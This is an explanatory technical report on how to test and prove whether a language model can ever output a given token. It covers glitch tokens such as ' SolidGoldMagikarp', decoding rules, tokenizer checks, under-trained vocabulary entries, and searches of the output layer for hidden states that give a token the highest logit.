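# How to verify that a language model can never output a given token

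## What it means for a model to be unable to say a token

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is an entry in the model's vocabulary, a fixed list of text pieces that may be whole words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or single bytes. GPT-2 and GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2019 and 2020, share a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Both models readily repeat nearly all of these tokens when asked, but hardly ever repeat a few of them. A failure to repeat a token does not by itself show whether some untried prompt would produce it or whether the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) exclude it under every prompt. Whether weights can exclude a token at all depends on how the model picks its tokens.

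### From a prompt to a token

A tokenizer cuts the prompt, the text that the model receives, into tokens, and the model replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers (768 in the smallest GPT-2). A stack of layers transforms these vectors, mixing information from earlier positions into later ones. The final normalisation then rescales each vector. The rescaled vector at the last position is the hidden state $h$. The prompt influences the logits for the next token only through $h$.

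The output layer holds one vector $w_t$ for every token $t$, and together these vectors make up the unembedding matrix. The model takes the dot product of $h$ with each of them (multiply the two lists entry by entry, then add up the products) and in some models adds a constant $b_t$, the bias. The result is the token's score, or logit:

$$z_t = w_t \cdot h + b_t$$

A decoding rule turns the logits into a choice. Greedy decoding takes the token with the highest logit. Sampling draws a token at random, with probabilities that come from the softmax function:

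$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature. A low temperature shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, and "temperature 0" usually means greedy decoding. The decoder adds the chosen token to the end of the text and runs the model again. A token that appears late in an answer is therefore also the next token after a longer prompt, which consists of the original prompt and the answer so far. So to show that a model can never output a token, it is enough to show that the token is never chosen next, whatever the prompt.

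For example, suppose a toy model uses two-number vectors, no bias and three tokens: A with the vector (3, 0), B with (1, 2) and C with (2, 1). If a prompt leads to the hidden state (2, 1), the logits are 6 for A, 4 for B and 5 for C. Greedy decoding outputs A. Sampling at temperature 1 outputs A about 67% of the time, C 24% and B 9%.

### Why "never" depends on the decoding rule

In the toy model, token C's vector is the average of the other two tokens' vectors, so for any hidden state its logit is halfway between theirs and cannot exceed both. Greedy decoding therefore never picks C, except perhaps in a tie, but sampling from the hidden state above picks it about a quarter of the time. The claim that C is "unspeakable" is neither true nor false until the decoding rule is specified.

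Under plain softmax sampling in exact arithmetic, every model can output every token in its vocabulary, because $e$ raised to any finite power is positive. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) contrasts softmax with sparsemax, an alternative that can give low-scoring tokens a probability of exactly zero.

A token's probability can be positive but extremely small. At temperature 1, a token whose logit is below the highest by a gap $g$ has $e^{-g}$ times the probability of the most likely token. For a gap of 40, that is about 4 in $10^{18}$. A system drawing a billion tokens a second from this distribution would take more than seven years, on average, to produce the token once. Rounding can also turn a positive probability into zero. The smallest positive number in 16-bit half precision is about $6 \times 10^{-8}$, so a program that stores probabilities in that format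 rounds the token's probability to zero once the gap exceeds about 17. In 32-bit precision, this happens at a gap of around 100. These zeros come from the number format, and the same logits would give a positive probability in a wide enough format.

Most deployed systems sample from a shortened list of tokens, so a token left off the list has zero probability of being sampled at that step. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Min-p sampling drops every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most probable token's. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson et al., 2023) proves that truncating at a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has nonzero probability in the true distribution of language, though the threshold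 also discards some legitimate tokens.

A sampling filter can exclude many words that human writers use. Awad, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Sampling*, took 100 moderately rare English words and found ten passages for each in books from before 1919. They gave each model the 256 tokens before the word and checked whether every token of the word would have survived the filter. Under commonly recommended settings, between 22% and 57% of the words, depending on the model, lost at least one token in all ten passages. These figures cover only ten passages per word under particular filter settings, so they are not evidence that any word is out of reach of every prompt. The list included words like "crimson" and "strangers", which a chat model would presumably repeat if a user asked.

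All three filters keep the most probable token, so any token that a prompt produces under greedy decoding remains possible for that prompt under each filter. But the filters can also allow tokens that greedy decoding would not choose. With $k = 2$, for example, the toy model's hidden state above leaves both A and C on the list, and sampling picks C about 27% of the time. A proof that a token is impossible under greedy decoding therefore does not carry over to a chatbot that samples from its top 20 tokens. Below, "unspeakable" refers to greedy decoding unless stated otherwise.

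### How the question arose

*SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) reported a set of tokens that GPT models seemed unable to repeat. Rumbelow and Watkins had been clustering GPT tokens by the similarity of their vectors, and the same strange strings kept turning up nearest to the cluster centres. These included " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan" (the leading space is part of each token), and "cloneembedreportprint". When they asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it returned "distribute". For " TheNitromeFan" it returned "182".

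Rumbelow and Watkins then wrote twelve versions of the request "Please can you repeat back the string" and ran them at temperature 0 on davinci-instruct-beta, a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. The completions included evasions ("I can't hear you"), unrelated words, nonsense spelled out letter by letter, and insults. They next tested all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary with similar prompts, matched the replies automatically, and ruled out all but a few thousand. A second round, in which ChatGPT had to repeat lists of 50 tokens, left 374. They judged about 133 of these "truly weird" and the other 241 "merely confused", such as "bsite", which came back as "website". They partly explained the weird tokens by suggesting that these had played very little part in the models' training.

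Rumbelow and Watkins wrote that many of the tokens "appear to be unspeakable". They were right to say "appear", because they had only observed the model's behaviour. Some of these prompts gave different answers on different runs at temperature 0, although greedy decoding should always return the same answer to the same prompt. They guessed that several logits were so close together that small floating-point errors determined which token was chosen.

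A post soon afterwards examined GPT-2's weights, which OpenAI had published, rather than its behaviour, and separated two cases. It called a token unspeakable if there is no direction along which its vector in the unembedding matrix has the largest projection of any token's, so that no internal activation can make the model output it at temperature 0. It called a token hard-to-speak if another token's vector has a larger projection along the token's own direction. The obvious way for a model to produce a token is to align the hidden state with that token's vector, but for a hard-to-speak token this gives another token a higher score, so the model has to use a different direction.

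The toy model can show the difference if we add a fourth token D with the vector (0, 1). The hidden state (0, 1) points in D's direction, but it gives D a logit of 1 and B a logit of 2, so B has the highest logit. The hidden state (−1, 0) gives D a logit of 0 and all the others negative logits, so D has the highest. In the post's terms, D is hard-to-speak and C is unspeakable.

The post's lists of GPT-2 tokens need more caution than its definitions, because its author later added a warning that a bug in the code had changed the conclusions and that there were probably fewer truly unspeakable tokens than the text suggested. A year before the post, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, checked seven widely used language models, including GPT-2, and found no token that was unreachable from every hidden state.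 Pappalardo (2026), in *Estimating Silenced Tokens in Quantized LLMs*, also found none in the smallest GPT-2 at full precision.

Both of the post's terms describe the geometry of the output layer, but a user who wonders whether a model can say something is asking about prompts. This report therefore gives the terms wider meanings. An unspeakable token is one that no prompt can make the model output under the stated decoding rule. A hard-to-speak token is one that some prompt can produce, though such prompts are rare or difficult to find. The established word for the post's narrower "unspeakable" is *unargmaxable*, which Grivas and his co-authors introduced for a token that no hidden state gives the highest logit. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) describes such a token as one that is always less probable than some other token.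 The post's "hard-to-speak" has no equivalent here, because when one direct route to a token fails, many, few or no prompts may reach it by another.

In the toy model, the hidden state (1, 1) gives A, B and C a logit of 3 each, and a decoder that breaks ties by vocabulary position might output C. Pappalardo counts only strict wins, because the tie rule, not the model, decides the outcome of a tie. That convention is sensible for studying weights, but for a claim about what a particular piece of software can output, a tie that the software resolves in the token's favour has to count as a win.

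### Three claims of increasing strength

People who say that a model "can't say" a token may have any of these in mind:

1. The model did not output the token when asked.
2. No prompt makes the model output the token.
3. No hidden state makes the model output the token.

A model's failure to repeat a token on request is only weak evidence about how it would respond to other prompts. In a follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), Rumbelow and Watkins tested GPT-2 and GPT-J, an open model with nearly the same vocabulary. Direct requests to repeat the anomalous strings almost never worked on these models, which had not been trained to follow instructions. So Rumbelow and Watkins showed each model three examples of a string followed by its copy, then the anomalous string, and let the model continue the pattern. The smallest GPT-2 repeated 18 of 85 anomalous strings, the largest GPT-2 repeated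 43, and GPT-J repeated 17. These rates are poor, since the same models copied between 82 and 100 of 100 ordinary words, but they are far from zero, and only the prompt had changed.

When asked for " Dragonbound", GPT-3 always produced "Deity", but it could produce " Dragonbound" when asked for a different anomalous token, "龍喚士".

A model can often build a token's string from shorter tokens, so repeating the string correctly doesn't prove that the model can output the token itself. Proving that requires finding the token's ID in the output.

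Testing cannot establish that no prompt will make the model output the token, which is the claim that matters to a user. GPT-2 reads at most 1,024 tokens at a time, so the number of possible prompts is finite, but there are about $10^{4814}$ prompts of the full length alone.

The claim that no hidden state gives the token the highest logit is stronger still, because every prompt acts on the logits through a hidden state. If no hidden state does this, no prompt can. The converse does not hold because, as Pappalardo points out, a token may have the highest logit only for hidden states that the model never produces for any real input. Such a token would be unspeakable but not unargmaxable, so a count of unargmaxable tokens can only understate how many tokens greedy decoding will never output.

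The strongest claim, which covers all hidden states, is the easiest to prove because it involves only the output layer, whereas a claim about all prompts involves every layer of the network, including the nonlinear steps. In the output layer, each logit is a dot product plus a constant (the bias). When there is no bias, the claim depends on whether the token's vector lies inside the convex hull of the other tokens' vectors, which is the set of their weighted averages.

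### Three possible verdicts

A witness is a prompt that makes the model output the token. One witness proves that the token is speakable, and anyone with the same weights can rerun it. No number of failed prompts can prove that the token is unspeakable, because the next prompt might succeed. That proof requires a certificate, which is a set of numbers that anyone can check and that proves no witness exists.

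A token can be shown speakable, proved unspeakable, or left undetermined. Even after a million failed prompts, it remains undetermined. Pappalardo sorts tokens into "safe" (some hidden state gives the token the highest score), "proven silenced" (none does) and "flagged" (close to trapped, with no proof). A "proven silenced" token is unspeakable under greedy decoding, ties aside, but a "safe" token remains undetermined until someone finds a prompt that leads to such a hidden state.

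Fine-tuning a model on examples of a token until it outputs that token doesn't show that the original model could output it. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and with them the hidden states that prompts lead to, the unembedding matrix, or both. Much smaller changes to the weights can also affect whether a model can output a token. Pappalardo found that Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, has no unargmaxable tokens at full precision. Rounding its weights to 8 bits, a routine way to save memory, produced between 160 and 284, depending on the rounding scheme.

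Hosted models can also change without notice. When Rumbelow and Watkins first asked ChatGPT to repeat " Smartstocks", it answered "Followers". A couple of weeks later it answered "406", and afterwards it stalled at the opening quotation mark. Any claim that a model cannot output a token therefore has to specify the exact weights, numerical precision, tokenizer and decoding rule.

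## Choosing the token and testing it with prompts

A model may fail to repeat a string for reasons unrelated to the token being tested. The prompt may never have contained that token, or the software around the model may have removed it from the reply. A few tokenizer checks before prompting rule out these false alarms.

### Checks on the tokenizer

The target has to be a single token in the vocabulary of the model being tested, and vocabularies differ. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is one token for GPT-2 and GPT-3, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 use a newer tokenizer, cl100k_base, which splits it into " Solid", "Gold", "Mag", "ik" and "arp". All five are common, and GPT-4 handles them without trouble, as Yedidia reported in *SmartyHeaderCode* (2023).

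The text around the target can also change how it is tokenized. In cl100k_base, some tokens begin with a punctuation mark, such as "$PostalCodesNL", and a space before such a token changes how the tokenizer splits the string. The safe procedure is to tokenize the complete prompt and check for the target's ID. With an open model, the tester can also bypass the tokenizer and insert the ID directly.

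Some tokens never appear when text is tokenized. Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from single bytes and repeatedly joins neighbouring pieces according to a fixed list of merge rules. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) converted each token to its string and tokenized the string again. They call a token unreachable if this doesn't return its original ID. Cohere's Command R model has over 1,400 unreachable emoji tokens, all added manually to the vocabulary.

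*Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) extends this round trip to tokens that do not decode to valid text. It also warns that some tokenizers skip the merge rules whenever a whole chunk of text matches a vocabulary entry. Every token passes the test when this shortcut is on, so the tester has to switch it off to see what the merge rules produce.

The term "unreachable" applies only to a model's input. The unembedding matrix has a vector for every token ID, and greedy decoding can pick any of them without using the merge rules. A failed round trip also doesn't prove that the token was absent from training. Land and Bartolo found over 200 unreachable tokens in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, most of them runs of spaces and line breaks. Many had appeared in the training data, partly because a later version of the tokenizer software behaved differently.

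A token may also hold only part of a character. UTF-8 encodes each character as one to four bytes, and BPE can produce a token that contains, say, the first two bytes of a three-byte character. Such a token displays as a replacement symbol or as nothing, so only its ID shows whether the model produced it. Thirteen of the 256 byte values never occur in valid UTF-8, but many vocabularies include tokens for them.

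Special tokens mark things like the start of a document or the end of a chat turn. The input software may strip them from a user's text or split them into ordinary tokens. Models can also have rows in the unembedding matrix that correspond to no token. For example, GPT-J has 50,400 rows, but its GPT-2 tokenizer has 50,257 entries. A padding row gets a logit like any other row, but the decoder has no text to print for it.

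Finally, a provider can block a token in software, for example by setting its logit to minus infinity before decoding. The service then never outputs the token, even if the model's weights would allow it. Users of a hosted model usually cannot see such a block, so they are testing the service, not the model itself. A tester who has downloaded the weights can switch off every filter.

### Why some tokens get little training

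Developers usually build the tokenizer first, from a fairly small sample of text, and then train the model on a larger, different collection. To build a BPE vocabulary, a program finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces, adds the joined pair as a new token, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. A string repeated many times in one unusual document can therefore become a token even if it hardly occurs in the model's training data.

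The developers of StarCoder2, a code model, published the data behind their tokenizer, so Land and Bartolo could look for the sources of its odd tokens. Several Swiss German tokens came from a single file of solutions to a Wordle game. Some long tokens made of run-together "Lorem ipsum" text came from one document illustrating Java variable names. *From Where Words Come* (2026) reports the same pattern in a newly trained code tokenizer. Under-trained tokens appeared within its first 5,000 merges, including "PHPFHIR", which occurs in only one project. The number of repositories a merge came from was a better indicator of under-trained tokens than the number of programming languages.

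BPE also leaves fragments in the vocabulary. The token " TheNitrome" exists because BPE created it as an intermediate step in building " TheNitromeFan". The tokenizer encodes the longer string as the longer token, so the fragment rarely appears in the model's input.

A model uses an input vector to read a token and a vector in the unembedding matrix to score it. In "tied" models, these are the same vector. In an untied model, the input vector of a token that never appears in the training data gets no training signal, though weight decay, a routine step that shrinks weights a little at every update, may pull it towards zero.

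The token's output vector still changes at every training step, because the softmax covers the whole vocabulary and training lowers the logit of every token that is not the correct next one. Tokens that are never correct all receive nearly the same updates, so their output vectors end up pointing in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo suggest that the model may learn a constant component in its hidden states that gives all these tokens very negative logits. This would explain why under-trained tokens are so hard to produce. But training would only have made this component typical of hidden states, so some prompts may still produce hidden states without it.

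### Ranking and testing a whole vocabulary

To turn this account into a procedure, Land and Bartolo first set aside the unreachable tokens and the partial characters, because they could not automatically build text prompts for them. They then ranked the remaining tokens by how untrained their vectors looked.

For tied models, the ranking needs a reference set $R$ of entries that are almost certainly untrained, such as reserved tokens or padding rows. The average of their output vectors is

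$$u = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} w_i$$

and each token $t$ gets a cosine distance from that average:

$$C_t = 1 - \frac{w_t \cdot u}{\|w_t\|\,\|u\|}$$

The distance is 0 when the two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are perpendicular, so the tokens with the smallest distances are the most suspicious. For untied models, Land and Bartolo used the length of the input vector, $\|e_t\|$, with the shortest vectors the most suspicious. This measure needs no reference set, but it depends on how the developers initialised the vectors and applied weight decay. On OLMo, whose training data is public, both kinds of indicator correlated strongly with how often each token had occurred in training.

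Finally, Land and Bartolo tested each token in the most suspicious 2% with three prompts. The first described a device that repeats its input exactly, followed by a long series of identical examples. The second imitated an assistant explaining what a phrase means, and the third repeated the token many times. The model generated three tokens at temperature 0 for each prompt, and the researchers recorded the tested token's highest probability across these nine positions. They counted the token as confirmed if that probability was below 1%.

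They ran the procedure on 24 models and typically confirmed between 5% and 50% of the candidates, or roughly 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. The results fit the explanation from mismatched data:

| Model | Origin of its tokenizer | Confirmed / tested | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Built from the model's own training data | 10 / 993 | 1% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | 175 / 993 | 18% |
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | 67 / 999 | 7% |
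| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2 | 200 / 999 | 20% |
| Llama 3 8B | cl100k_base, extended | 556 / 2,540 | 22% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | cl100k_base, extended | 2,450 / 2,966 | 83% |

When Land and Bartolo prompted OLMo with all 49,575 testable tokens, 191 met the criterion. The 2% shortlist had included 175 of them and missed 16.

"Confirmed" here means the token stayed below a probability threshold at nine positions. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is confirmed for GPT-J but not for the two GPT-2 models, although all three have the same tokenizer. Land and Bartolo would also not have confirmed a token that reached 5%, even though greedy decoding would usually choose another token.

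At least in untied models, the ranking indicates how well a model has learned to process a token as input more than whether it can output the token. For example, the start-of-text marker in AI21's Jamba model had clearly occurred in training, yet its highest output probability was about $10^{-8}$. The marker occurs at the beginning of documents, so the model receives it as input but never has to predict it.

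### What other methods count as a failure

Later methods differ in how they search the vocabulary and in what they count as a "glitch token", the usual name for a token that causes strange behaviour. In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked models to repeat each token's string, spell it with hyphens, and state its length. They counted a token as a glitch token if the model failed any of these tasks, and found 7,895 across seven models. Since these tokens lay close together in the space of input vectors, their tool GlitchHunter groups tokens into clusters, tests a 5% sample of each, and keeps narrowing down the clusters that contain failures. It needed about a quarter as many tokens of model input and output as a full pass through the vocabulary. Over 99% of the tokens it flagged were real failures, but it missed more than a third of those that a full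 pass would have found.

A token that fails only the length task is no candidate for unspeakability, since the correct answer is a number. The rule in *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) is closer to the purpose here: a token counts only if the model fails to repeat it under all three of their templates. To decide which tokens to test first, Wu and colleagues look at the model's uncertainty about what comes next, measured by the entropy of its predictions:

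$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. The search uses gradients to estimate which nearby tokens would raise the entropy most, tests them, and continues from the best one. Across ten models, an average of 612 of the first 1,000 tokens it picked were glitch tokens. However, the search may be late to reach tokens for which the model confidently returns the wrong word, because their entropy is low.

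In *GlitchCleaner*, Fan, Li and Li (2026) tested every token in the vocabulary with a single repetition prompt. Their main aim was to repair glitch tokens, so they trained small additional weights that switch on when one appears in the input. On average, the models then repeated 87% of the strings they had failed to repeat before. As with any fine-tuning, this doesn't show what the original weights could output.

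The counts for Llama 2 7B show most clearly how much the definition matters. Land and Bartolo confirmed 20 tokens out of 639 candidates in the base model, the version before chat training. In the chat version, Li and colleagues' recall figures imply about 2,300 glitch tokens, and Fan and colleagues counted 4,743. Li and colleagues used a broader definition than Fan and colleagues but found about half as many, probably because their prompts included worked examples of each task and Fan and colleagues' single prompt did not.

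Recent open models still often fail when simply asked to repeat a token. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave ten models every token in their vocabularies with the instruction "Repeat the string" and required an exact match. Qwen3.8-27B failed on 16,884 tokens (6.8% of its vocabulary), Gemma 4 31B on 21,740 (8.3%) and GLM-4.7-Flash on 12,204 (7.9%). These counts may include tokens that the models can output, because one prompt per token is a much weaker test than Land and Bartolo's, and the exact-match requirement counts a reply as a failure even if it only drops a leading space.

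### The lists for ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

OpenAI has not published the weights of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so early searches on these models relied on prompts alone. Yedidia went through tokens 98,000 to 99,999 of cl100k_base, where long and rare strings are common, and asked the models to repeat each token and to spell it out. Only three were "unspeakable", meaning the models could hardly repeat them: "SmartyHeaderCode", "APolynomial" and " davidjl". The models repeated a much larger group correctly, including "edTextBox" and "legalArgumentException", but produced creative misspellings when asked to spell them out.

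Failing to spell a token doesn't show that a model can't output it. The model can repeat a token just by copying it, but to spell it, the model has to know which letters it contains, and the token's ID doesn't provide them. If a model repeats a token and then misspells it, it may well have output the token, so that token does not belong on a list of candidates.

Yedidia's remaining group consisted of word endings such as "ournemouth", which GPT-3.5 occasionally got wrong. Fell (2023), in *A Search for More ChatGPT / GPT-3.5 / GPT-4 “Unspeakable” Glitch Tokens*, found many more of these, such as "oralType", which ChatGPT completed to "TemporalType". Fell had ChatGPT repeat tokens 70,000 to 97,999 in lists of 200, then tested each token missing from its output in separate conversations. This turned up 38 "unspeakable" tokens and 11 that Fell called "polysemantic" because ChatGPT read them as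 a different word each time. Of these 11, " ForCanBeConverted" varied the most.

Four of the 38 tokens no longer failed when Fell changed the setting and sent them to gpt-3.5-turbo at temperature 0 through OpenAI's developer site. Fell also found false positives. After heavy use of glitch tokens in one conversation, some ordinary tokens started to fail too, so each test needs a fresh conversation.

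Land and Bartolo later gave hosted models a more natural reason to copy. They presented the candidates as passwords in a Python list and asked the model to put each one, unchanged, on its own line. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o altered many of them. Claude 2.1 failed on some candidates from its own tokenizer, but the Claude 3 models had no trouble with these. There is less evidence about the newest closed models. Tang and colleagues cite a bug report about GPT-6 and a forum post about Claude Opus 5 as signs that the problem persists, but neither is a test of a whole vocabulary.

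### Why failing to repeat a token is weak evidence

A repetition prompt tests both whether the model can recognise the token in the prompt and whether it can output it. In an untied model, an under-trained token may have an input vector close to zero, which gives the later layers almost no information about which token they received. The model may then fail to repeat the token even if its output layer could produce it easily.

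Tang and colleagues measured how much of the failure comes from the input. For each failing token, they looked for a sequence of ordinary tokens that spells the same string and put that sequence in the prompt instead, without changing the model's weights. This fixed between 76% and 90% of the repetition failures, depending on the model, so in most cases the model could produce the string when the prompt spelled it with ordinary tokens.

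This doesn't prove that the failing tokens are speakable, though. Tang and colleagues compared strings, not token IDs, and a model that reads a string as several tokens may also write it as several tokens. Their result removes most of the evidence that these tokens are unspeakable, but it doesn't provide a witness for any of them.

Unusual sequences of ordinary tokens can also cause failures. Yedidia had GPT-2 build a string by always taking the least likely next token, excluding anomalous tokens. GPT-2 garbled this string when prompted to repeat it, but correctly copied a longer string of random letters. A prompt containing a glitch token is usually an unlikely sequence too, so some of the odd behaviour may come from the sequence rather than the token.

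Chat training can also make a model fail the test, because the model may correct what looks like a typing error, complete a word fragment, translate a foreign word or ask what the user meant. When GPT-4 refused to repeat an offensive word, Li and colleagues scored the refusal as a failure. Land and Bartolo noticed that models often drop a leading space after a quotation mark even with normal tokens.

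Three templates with three positions each give only nine observations. Because the tester chose the templates by hand, their failures don't support a statistical estimate for other prompts. Such an estimate requires random sampling, which a later section covers.

### A stronger test, with controls

A good behavioural test rules out these other explanations one at a time. It should run on downloaded weights with greedy decoding and record the target's logit and rank at every output position. If the target has the highest logit at any position, the tokens before that position form a witness and the search can stop.

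Asking the model to copy the target from context is the most promising way to make it output the token. The strongest prompts follow the pattern that Rumbelow and Watkins used on GPT-2, with several copied strings before the target. Plain repetition of the target, as in Land and Bartolo's third prompt, is also worth trying, as is a natural context if one exists. For a word ending like "ournemouth", that might be a sentence about a seaside town that breaks off after the "B". Each of these should be run both with the target's own ID in the prompt and with its string spelled in other tokens. The second version avoids using a bad input vector, but it may also encourage the model to spell its answer in other tokens.

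With a chat model, the tester can write the start of the reply and let the model continue, as Wu and colleagues do. This prevents most refusals and leaves less room for comments. The tester can also give the same weights raw text without chat formatting. If the base model is available, the tester should run the same tests on it, since it has not learned to correct or refuse. A witness for the base model is worth trying on the chat model, but it proves nothing about the chat model, whose weights differ. The target should count as a serious candidate only after every template has failed to produce it.

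None of these failures can be interpreted without control tokens, run through exactly the same prompts:

| Control | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary tokens with a similar length, script and leading space | Whether the prompt makes the model copy at all |
| A random string made of common tokens | Whether the model copies unfamiliar strings |
| A rare token with a known witness, run on that witness | Whether the scoring recognises a success |
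| Reserved tokens, impossible bytes or padding rows | How low the logit of an untrained entry falls |

If ordinary tokens fail too, the prompt is at fault and the test gives no information about the target. Untrained controls are harder to find, because supposedly unused tokens sometimes appear in training data, for example in web pages about language models. Developers can add reliable ones before training. *MUTANT* (2025), a study of tokenizers for several languages, added dummy tokens that never occurred in the training data and used their average vector as a reference for finding glitch tokens.

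The next step depends on the target's best rank. If the target comes second or third in some template, a similar prompt probably ranks it first, and small changes to the prompt or an automated search may find one. If the target stays near the bottom of the ranking, next to the padding rows, while the ordinary controls come first in every template, more prompts of the same kind are unlikely to help. Its status is still undetermined, but it is a good candidate for direct examination of the output layer.

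## Searching for a hidden state that produces the token

A tester who has the weights doesn't need a prompt and can use any vector of the right dimension as the hidden state. Multiplying that vector by the unembedding matrix shows which token gets the highest logit. If that token is the target, the vector is a witness that the target is *argmaxable*, the opposite of unargmaxable. This doesn't show whether any prompt leads to that hidden state.

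Three kinds of search can quickly find a hidden state that produces the token. None can prove that no such state exists, because each tries a limited number of hidden states out of infinitely many.

### The token's own direction

The dot product of two vectors of fixed length is largest when they point the same way, so the obvious first guess is to set the hidden state equal to the target's own vector, $h = w_t$. The target passes this own-direction test if

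$$w_t \cdot w_t > w_j \cdot w_t \quad \text{for every other token } j$$

A new toy model with five tokens, two-number vectors and no bias shows what can happen:

| Token | Vector | Its logit in its own direction | Highest logit in that direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 4 | A, 4 |
| B | (−1, 2) | 5 | B, 5 |
| C | (−1, −2) | 5 | C, 5 |
| D | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.05 | A, 0.4 |
| E | (1, 0.8) | 1.64 | A, 2 |

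A, B and C pass, so they are argmaxable. E fails because, in E's direction, A gets a logit of 2 and E gets 1.64. But the hidden state (2, 3) gives E a logit of 4.4 and gives A and B 4 each, so E is argmaxable too. D also fails, and no hidden state gives it the highest logit, as the next section proves. Failing the test therefore doesn't show whether a token is argmaxable.

When the hidden state points in the direction of the target's vector $w_t$, another token can score higher only if its vector is longer. The dot product $w_j \cdot w_t$ is at most $\|w_j\|\,\|w_t\|$, so it can exceed $\|w_t\|^2$ only if $\|w_j\|$ is greater than $\|w_t\|$. If all the vectors in a vocabulary were different but had the same length, every token would score highest in its own direction. Tokens with short vectors are therefore more likely to fail this test, especially when a longer vector points in nearly the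 same direction.

The 2023 post on GPT-2's weights applied this test to the whole vocabulary. In the smallest GPT-2, 59 of the 50,257 tokens failed, and a single token, " pione" (a fragment of " pioneer"), outscored 53 of them. Most of the 59 were single bytes, including 32 control characters and 12 of the 13 byte values that never occur in valid UTF-8. The printable ones included " externalTo", "quickShip", "InstoreAndOnline" and " TheNitrome".

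For GPT-2 XL, the largest version, the post listed only printable tokens. It found 33 failures, compared with 14 printable ones in the small model. Of the 33, 29 lost to "rawdownload", including " pione", which had beaten "rawdownload" in the small model. The XL list also contained more fragments of ordinary words, such as " practition", " antidepress" and " councill".

This pattern fits the previous section's account of under-trained tokens. If training pushes a group of tokens' vectors in nearly the same direction, the token with the longest vector can get a higher logit than any other token in the group, even when the hidden state points along that other token's vector.

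The lists are provisional because the post's code has a bug. Neither contains " SolidGoldMagikarp". If the token is still absent from both after the bug is fixed, its own vector is a hidden state that gives it the highest logit in both models.

The same author had expected GPT-2, when prompted for one of the failing tokens at temperature 0, to output " pione" instead. The model didn't output the failing tokens, but it didn't output " pione" either, so the hidden states from those prompts were apparently not close to the target token's own direction. This makes a failed test a weaker predictor of the model's behaviour, but a pass still proves that the token is argmaxable.

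The token's own direction also depends on an arbitrary choice of origin. Subtracting the same vector $v$ from every token's vector lowers every logit by $v \cdot h$, so it never changes which token has the highest logit for a given hidden state $h$. But it does change the direction of each token's vector, so a tester can also try $h = w_t - v$. A natural choice for $v$ is the average of all the token vectors. Subtracting it removes what the vectors have in common and may find a witness that testing $h = w_t$ missed.

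### Random directions

Another approach is to draw hidden states at random and record which tokens win. In the toy model, E wins in every direction between 51.3 and 59.0 degrees, measured anticlockwise from A's vector. This range covers about 2.1% of all directions. E's own vector points at 38.7 degrees, outside the range, but 100 random directions have an 88% chance of including at least one where E wins.

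The author of another 2023 post tried this on GPT-J, which uses vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each of 3 million random hidden states consisted of 4,096 independent draws from a normal distribution, which makes every direction equally likely. The program took the dot product with the vectors of all 50,257 tokens and recorded the winner. A control run used a vocabulary of random vectors of the same size:

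| | GPT-J's vectors | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Average wins per token | 60 | 60 |
| Fewest wins | 0 | 16 |
| Most wins | 1,760 | 146 |
| Tokens with no wins | 510 | 0 |

Of the 133 "truly weird" tokens that Rumbelow and Watkins identified, 85 (64%) never won, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", compared with 1% of the whole vocabulary. The control shows that chance does not explain these zeros, since a token with an average share of the directions would almost certainly have won at least a few times.

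However, a share can be far below average without being zero. If a token wins in a fraction $p$ of all directions, the probability that it never wins in 3 million draws is $(1-p)^{3{,}000{,}000}$. This falls below 5% once $p$ exceeds

$$1 - 0.05^{1/3{,}000{,}000} \approx 10^{-6}$$

If a given token wins none of the draws, we can say with 95% confidence that it wins in at most about one in a million directions. Adding more draws lowers this limit but never brings it to zero.

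In high dimensions, the share of hidden states that produce a token can be far smaller than one in a million. Suppose one vector in the control vocabulary were half as long as the others. The full-length vectors have a length of about 64, so for a random hidden state their logits have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 64, and the highest is typically around 270. The shortened token's logits would have a standard deviation of only 32. To have the highest logit, the token would typically need one more than eight standard deviations above its average, which would happen less than once in 100 trillion draws.

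Yet the shortened token would easily pass the own-direction test, because its logit there is $32^2 = 1{,}024$, while the highest of the others is likely to be around 135. The test would therefore find a hidden state that produces the token, which trying 3 million random hidden states could not do.

The tokens that never won in the GPT-J run also included 72 of the first 93 in the vocabulary, which are single digits, letters and punctuation marks. At least 41 of those 72 were digits or letters. Language models routinely output such tokens, so the fact that a token never won in this experiment is weak evidence that a model can never output it.

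The GPT-J figures have a further problem. The post describes the vectors only as "token embeddings", and its argument assumes a tied model like GPT-2, but GPT-J is not tied. Hugging Face's documentation page, *GPT-J*, gives "False" as the default for the setting that ties the two matrices. The setting is also off in sayehs's *custom modeling of gpt-j-6b*, a user's copy of the model's settings and code, which creates a separate output layer with a bias term.

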